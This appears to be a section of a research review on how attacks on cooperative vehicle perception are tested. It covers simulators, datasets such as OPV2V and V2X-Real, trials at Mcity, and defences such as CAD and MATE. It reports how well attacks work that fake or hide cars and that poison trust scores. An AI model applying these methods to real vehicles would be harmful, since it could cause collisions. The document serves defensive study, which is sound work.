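Tests in simulators or on recorded data may not model the radio. Co-simulation adds a network simulator, which calculates whether each message arrives and how late. VaN3Twin, for example, joins the network simulator ns-3 to OpenCDA, a framework for cooperative driving. Such a test could show whether a false message reaches the ego vehicle before an honest agent's message contradicting it. The older VeReMi dataset and F2MD simulation framework do include attackers, but these mostly falsify their own vehicle's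 position and speed. Neither tool has LiDAR or camera data, so neither can test an attack on a detector or a feature map.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect real equipment to a simulation. Bolovinou, Hadjipavlis and colleagues did this with whole cars in *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026). Three cars drove on a test track in Greece while their messages fed a copy of the track in the CARLA simulator. Two cars shared the objects they detected, and the third sent only its own position. VaN3Twin lets virtual vehicles exchange messages with the real ones, so a researcher with three cars can test a scene with six.

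The platform's accuracy figures come from the simulation, and the researchers have not yet measured how closely it matches the track. When the simulator slows down, real messages can also arrive at a different time relative to the simulated traffic, so an attack that depends on timing could succeed in one run and fail in the next.

Small vehicles are a cheaper way to test real sensors and brakes together. Sato and colleagues used one for spoofing tests with Autoware, but it shared no data and drove at 15 km/h or less. Full-size cars on a test track come closest to real driving, but each scene takes time to stage, so researchers can run only a few.

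| Kind of test | Example | Sensors | Agents | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | MAST | Simulated camera, LiDAR, radar | 1 vehicle, 4 roadside stations | Edited detections or tracks |
| Closed-loop simulation | PosePert runs in CARLA | Simulated LiDAR | 2 vehicles | Feature maps altered during the drive |
| Traffic and radio co-simulation | VaN3Twin | Simulated | Variable | None in the Greek tests |
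| Vehicle in the loop | Bolovinou and colleagues | Real LiDAR, camera, satellite positioning | 3 real vehicles plus virtual ones | None |
| Small vehicle | Sato and colleagues | Real LiDAR | 1 vehicle | Real laser spoofing |
| Test-track recordings | Mcity | Real LiDAR, satellite positioning | 3 vehicles | Computed into the recordings |

Khan and colleagues recommend more work on test tracks and with hardware in the loop, but they accept that cost and safety rules are legitimate reasons for doing so few physical tests.

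### The datasets behind most results

*OPV2V* comes from two linked simulators, CARLA for the sensors and SUMO for the traffic. Its scenes have two to five connected vehicles with simulated 64-beam LiDAR. Clocks and positions are exact unless a researcher adds errors. The original scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists, so Zhang and colleagues had to change the simulation and retrain their models to include them.

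Adv-OPV2V is a version of *OPV2V* with attacks added. It specifies which vehicle is the attacker, which is the victim, and which object to invent or hide. Each case lasts ten frames, or one second, which is long enough to test a defence that judges single frames but too short for one that needs many frames to learn. PRBI, for example, needed about 100 frames to estimate the number of attackers among 15 vehicles.

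V2X-Real, recorded with real vehicles and roadside units, has the sensor noise and calibration differences that *OPV2V* lacks. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025) reports an average precision over several object classes at IoU 0.5 of 50.3 when the roadside units share data with each other and 37.3 when the vehicles do. The gap suggests that detection is easier for MAST's fixed roadside stations than it would be for moving cars.

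When researchers test an attack on V2X-Real, they compute the attack and add it to real recorded data. This is a good test of whether a defence copes with ordinary sensor errors, but it doesn't show that anyone could carry out the attack on a road.

### The trials at Mcity

The fourth dataset, Adv-MCity, comes from Mcity, a mock town at the University of Michigan for testing connected vehicles. Zhang and colleagues drove three Lincoln MKZ cars there, each with a 32-beam LiDAR, a precise positioning system and a V2X radio. One car was the attacker, one the victim and one an honest participant, with one or two ordinary cars as traffic. They staged a right turn on green, an unprotected left turn, a right turn at a T-junction and a merge from a parking place. They recorded each situation once with a false car added and once with a real car hidden, for a total of eight 5 s scenarios.

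Zhang and colleagues recorded sensor and radio data from three real cars, altered the recordings, and ran Baidu's Apollo driving software on the result. None of the cars came under attack while driving, so the stops and collisions they describe are Apollo's responses to altered recordings.

In the right-turn scenario, the attacker was more than 30 m from the victim, too far to place convincing false points directly in front of it. The attacker instead faked a moving car that would block the victim's path. This worked in 76% of frames with early fusion, and Apollo stopped to give way. With intermediate fusion, the attacker put a false obstacle directly in front of the victim in 92% of frames.

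In the merging scenario, the victim was pulling out of a parking place as another car approached from behind. The early-fusion attack hid that car for the first 45 frames and failed in the last five, too late to prevent the collision that Apollo reported. The intermediate-fusion attack hid the car in 96% of frames.

Across all eight scenarios, the success rates were close to those in simulation:

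| Attack | Simulation, share of cases | Mcity, share of frames |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion, false car | 86.0% | 87% |
| Early fusion, hidden car | 87.3% | 79% |
| Intermediate fusion, false car | 90.0% | 92% |
| Intermediate fusion, hidden car | 99.3% | 95% |

The Mcity results are decent evidence that the attacks work on data from real sensors, but weaker evidence of how often they work, because each figure comes from 200 frames across only four short scenes, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted their perception models to the LiDAR used at Mcity before the test.

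On the same recordings, CAD had a detection rate of 85.3% and a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. In the merging scenario, the victim's own LiDAR showed a cluster of points where the perception system reported no car, and CAD raised an alarm 2.1 s before the potential collision. The paper gives the warning time for the other scenarios as at least 1.5 s in one place and 1.5 s on average in another. A car at 50 km/h covers 21 m in 1.5 s and needs about 14 m to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², so it would have roughly half a second to start braking.

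Zhang and colleagues published code that reproduces their main simulated results in about a day of computing, but the 2024 version leaves out the Mcity case studies, so other researchers can't easily check those.

### Two studies with both kinds of data

In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, CAD caught 50.3% of single-frame PosePert attacks on the simulated dataset OPV2V but only 21.5% on the real dataset V2X-Real, with AttFusion as the fusion method on both. The rate fell because the occupancy maps from real data disagreed even in clean frames. Detection on OPV2V ranged from 47 to 73% across three fusion methods, but the V2X-Real result covers only AttFusion.

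The attack also differed between the datasets, so the switch to real data may not explain the whole drop. PosePert amplified its false features by a factor of 2.0 on the simulated OPV2V dataset and 1.2 on the real V2X-Real dataset, and in simulation CAD's detection rate rose with the amplification. Without any amplification, CAD caught 14% of attacks on simulated data and 12% on real data, but this comparison isn't quite fair either because the unamplified attack succeeded more often on the real data.

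CAD did very well at Mcity and very badly on V2X-Real. Both contain real sensor data, but the Mcity attacks added or hid whole cars, while PosePert only moved them. CAD also had no accurate road map for V2X-Real.

*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison. In its attack, TrustFlip, the attacker places a specially shaped object on the road, without compromising any vehicle. One honest vehicle fails to detect the object, while the others detect it normally. A defence that looks for disagreement may then blame the vehicle that missed the object and discard its data. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each of three defences penalised the targeted vehicle, with an ordinary car in the scene and with a car whose shape the researchers had altered.

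| Defence | *OPV2V*, ordinary car | V2X-Real, ordinary car | *OPV2V*, altered car | V2X-Real, altered car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 12.9 | 27.8 | 87.8 | 55.2 |
| MADE | 9.9 | 9.3 | 52.1 | 44.4 |
| LUCIA | 31.7 | 29.6 | 32.9 | 31.4 |

When there was no attack, MATE penalised an honest vehicle more than twice as often on real data as on simulated data. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noisier detections and tracks, which make honest vehicles disagree. The same noise interrupts the evidence that the TrustFlip attack needs, so the attack was less effective on real data. The results for MADE and LUCIA without an attack were nearly the same on real and simulated data. MADE's may have been stable because it sets its limits using honest examples.

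The PosePert tests held false alarms at 5%, and noisy real data led to more missed attacks. In the TrustFlip tests, MATE's trust threshold depended only on the number of tracks, and noisy data led to more false alarms. Reporting only one of these two rates can therefore hide the effect of noise on detection.

Liu and colleagues also built full-size versions of two of their objects and scanned them on a closed road. As intended, a detector missed the objects from behind and found them from the side. All vehicles were stationary and no defence was running, so the test confirms how the objects appear in LiDAR scans, but not that they would cause a group of moving cars to treat one of its members as unreliable.

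### What simulators usually leave out

The radio link may be the largest omission. In *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) recorded three cars and a roadside unit exchanging data over C-V2X, a V2X radio standard based on mobile-phone technology. They compared detection with an unlimited network and with the one they measured. With three partners, V2VNet needed 30 MB per frame, which would take 107 s to send. Its AP at IoU 0.5 fell from 0.75 to 0.23, about the same as a single car alone. CoSDH, a method designed to save bandwidth, sent 178.5 KB, and its AP fell only from 0.73 to 0.61.

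Even CoSDH's data took 893 ms to arrive. *Fresh, Not Full* (2026) points out that a receiver working at ten frames per second would merge data eight frames old. A car at 50 km/h travels 12 m during the delay. Zhang and colleagues planned their attacks one frame ahead and tested CAD with delays of 100 ms, so neither result covers a link this slow.

CAD's own messages would also take longer than the 10 ms that Zhang and colleagues estimated from recorded network traces. At about 1.6 Mbit/s, the rate implied by the CoSDH figures, one 10 KB map would take 50 ms to send. The slower transfer alone would raise CAD's total time from 92 ms to about 130 ms, longer than a LiDAR cycle.

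Packets also get lost. Even after Wu and colleagues reduced the data enough to fit the channel, the link lost 38% of packets. Zhang and colleagues tested their attacks with 10% of messages missing, which they described as the limit of an acceptable connection. Heavier losses would interrupt an attack more often, but they would also remove honest reports that could expose it. A missing report could also count against an honest agent if the defence doesn't detect that the radio failed.

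Clock errors affect recorded datasets too. According to Wu and colleagues, *V2V4Real*, DAIR-V2X and *V2X-Seq* have timing errors of 30 to 50 ms between agents. In that time, a car at 50 km/h moves 0.4 to 0.7 m, about as far as PosePert shifts it. Wu and colleagues also found visible misalignment between LiDAR points and camera images in some datasets. This misalignment can grow as a sensor mount loosens over months. A simulator with fixed calibration would not capture that change, and neither would a few days of recording.

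Bolovinou and colleagues tested rain, darkness and position errors of up to 2 m in the CARLA simulator. Sharing sensor data helped most at night, when a single vehicle detected least. Position errors above a moderate level mattered more than the weather or the number of agents. That ranking depends on how realistically the simulator reproduces the effect of rain on a sensor, which the researchers have not yet checked against their real cars.

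The attacker may also adapt to the defence. A simulator could easily include this, so leaving it out is the researchers' choice. Zhang and colleagues note that, besides falsifying its occupancy map, an attacker could send false data only to the victim, leaving other vehicles nothing to vote against. A simulator that delivers every message to every agent can't represent this selective delivery. TrustFlip goes further by using the defence itself as the means of attack, which a test that includes only compromised agents would never reveal.

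### What a study should report

Comparing two defences first requires knowing what each attacker knew and how many agents the attacker controlled. LUCIA's results against one and two Pretend Benign attackers show how much the number of attackers can matter. For cross-checking, the overlap between honest agents' views is just as important. In Adv-OPV2V, honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 m of the victim, so CAD would probably do worse on a road with fewer connected cars.

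The study should also report accuracy on clean data with and without the defence, the false-alarm rate, and the effect on driving. Most of the main studies describe the attacker's knowledge, usually full access to the perception model. The table shows what they report on the other points. A dash means the main results don't include that item.

| Defence | Compromised agents | Overlap of views | Clean accuracy | False-alarm rate | Driving outcome |
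|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 1–2 | Yes | – | Attacked frames only | Apollo on recordings |
| ROBOSAC | 1–4 of 5 | – | Yes | – | – |
| MADE | Up to 3 | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| MATE | 1–2 of 4 | Estimated in each frame | Plots only | – | – |
| PRBI | 1–4 of 5 | – | – | With attackers only | – |
| GLST | 1–4 | – | – | – | – |
| PoseGuard | 1 | Distance to honest vehicles | – | Set to 5% | Simulated driving |

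Liu and colleagues fill some of these gaps by running several defences on the same clean *OPV2V* scenes. With AttFusion, AP at IoU 0.5 was 88.6 without a defence, 87.4 with MADE and 80.8 with LUCIA. Excluding one honest vehicle from every frame lowered AP to 78.0, so the drop with LUCIA was almost three-quarters as large. With a late-fusion system, AP was 85.8 without MATE and 87.1 with it. These comparisons are approximate, because with another detector MATE appears to raise AP by 10 points, which suggests that the figures with and without a defence don't cover exactly the same frames.

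A false-alarm rate also needs a stated unit, such as a frame or a sequence of frames. MATE's 27.8% on V2X-Real is the share of ten-frame sequences in which trust in the chosen vehicle ended below the threshold, while MADE's 9.3% is a rate per frame. If errors in different frames were independent, MADE would wrongly flag that vehicle at least once in 62% of ten-frame sequences, so it could raise more false alarms than MATE despite its lower percentage.

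Studies report driving outcomes least often. In the CAD and PoseGuard studies, the vehicle responded to the attack but not to the defence's alarm. A more useful test would let the vehicle act on alarms, by ignoring an agent's data or slowing down. It would count collisions and needless stops, both with and without an attacker.
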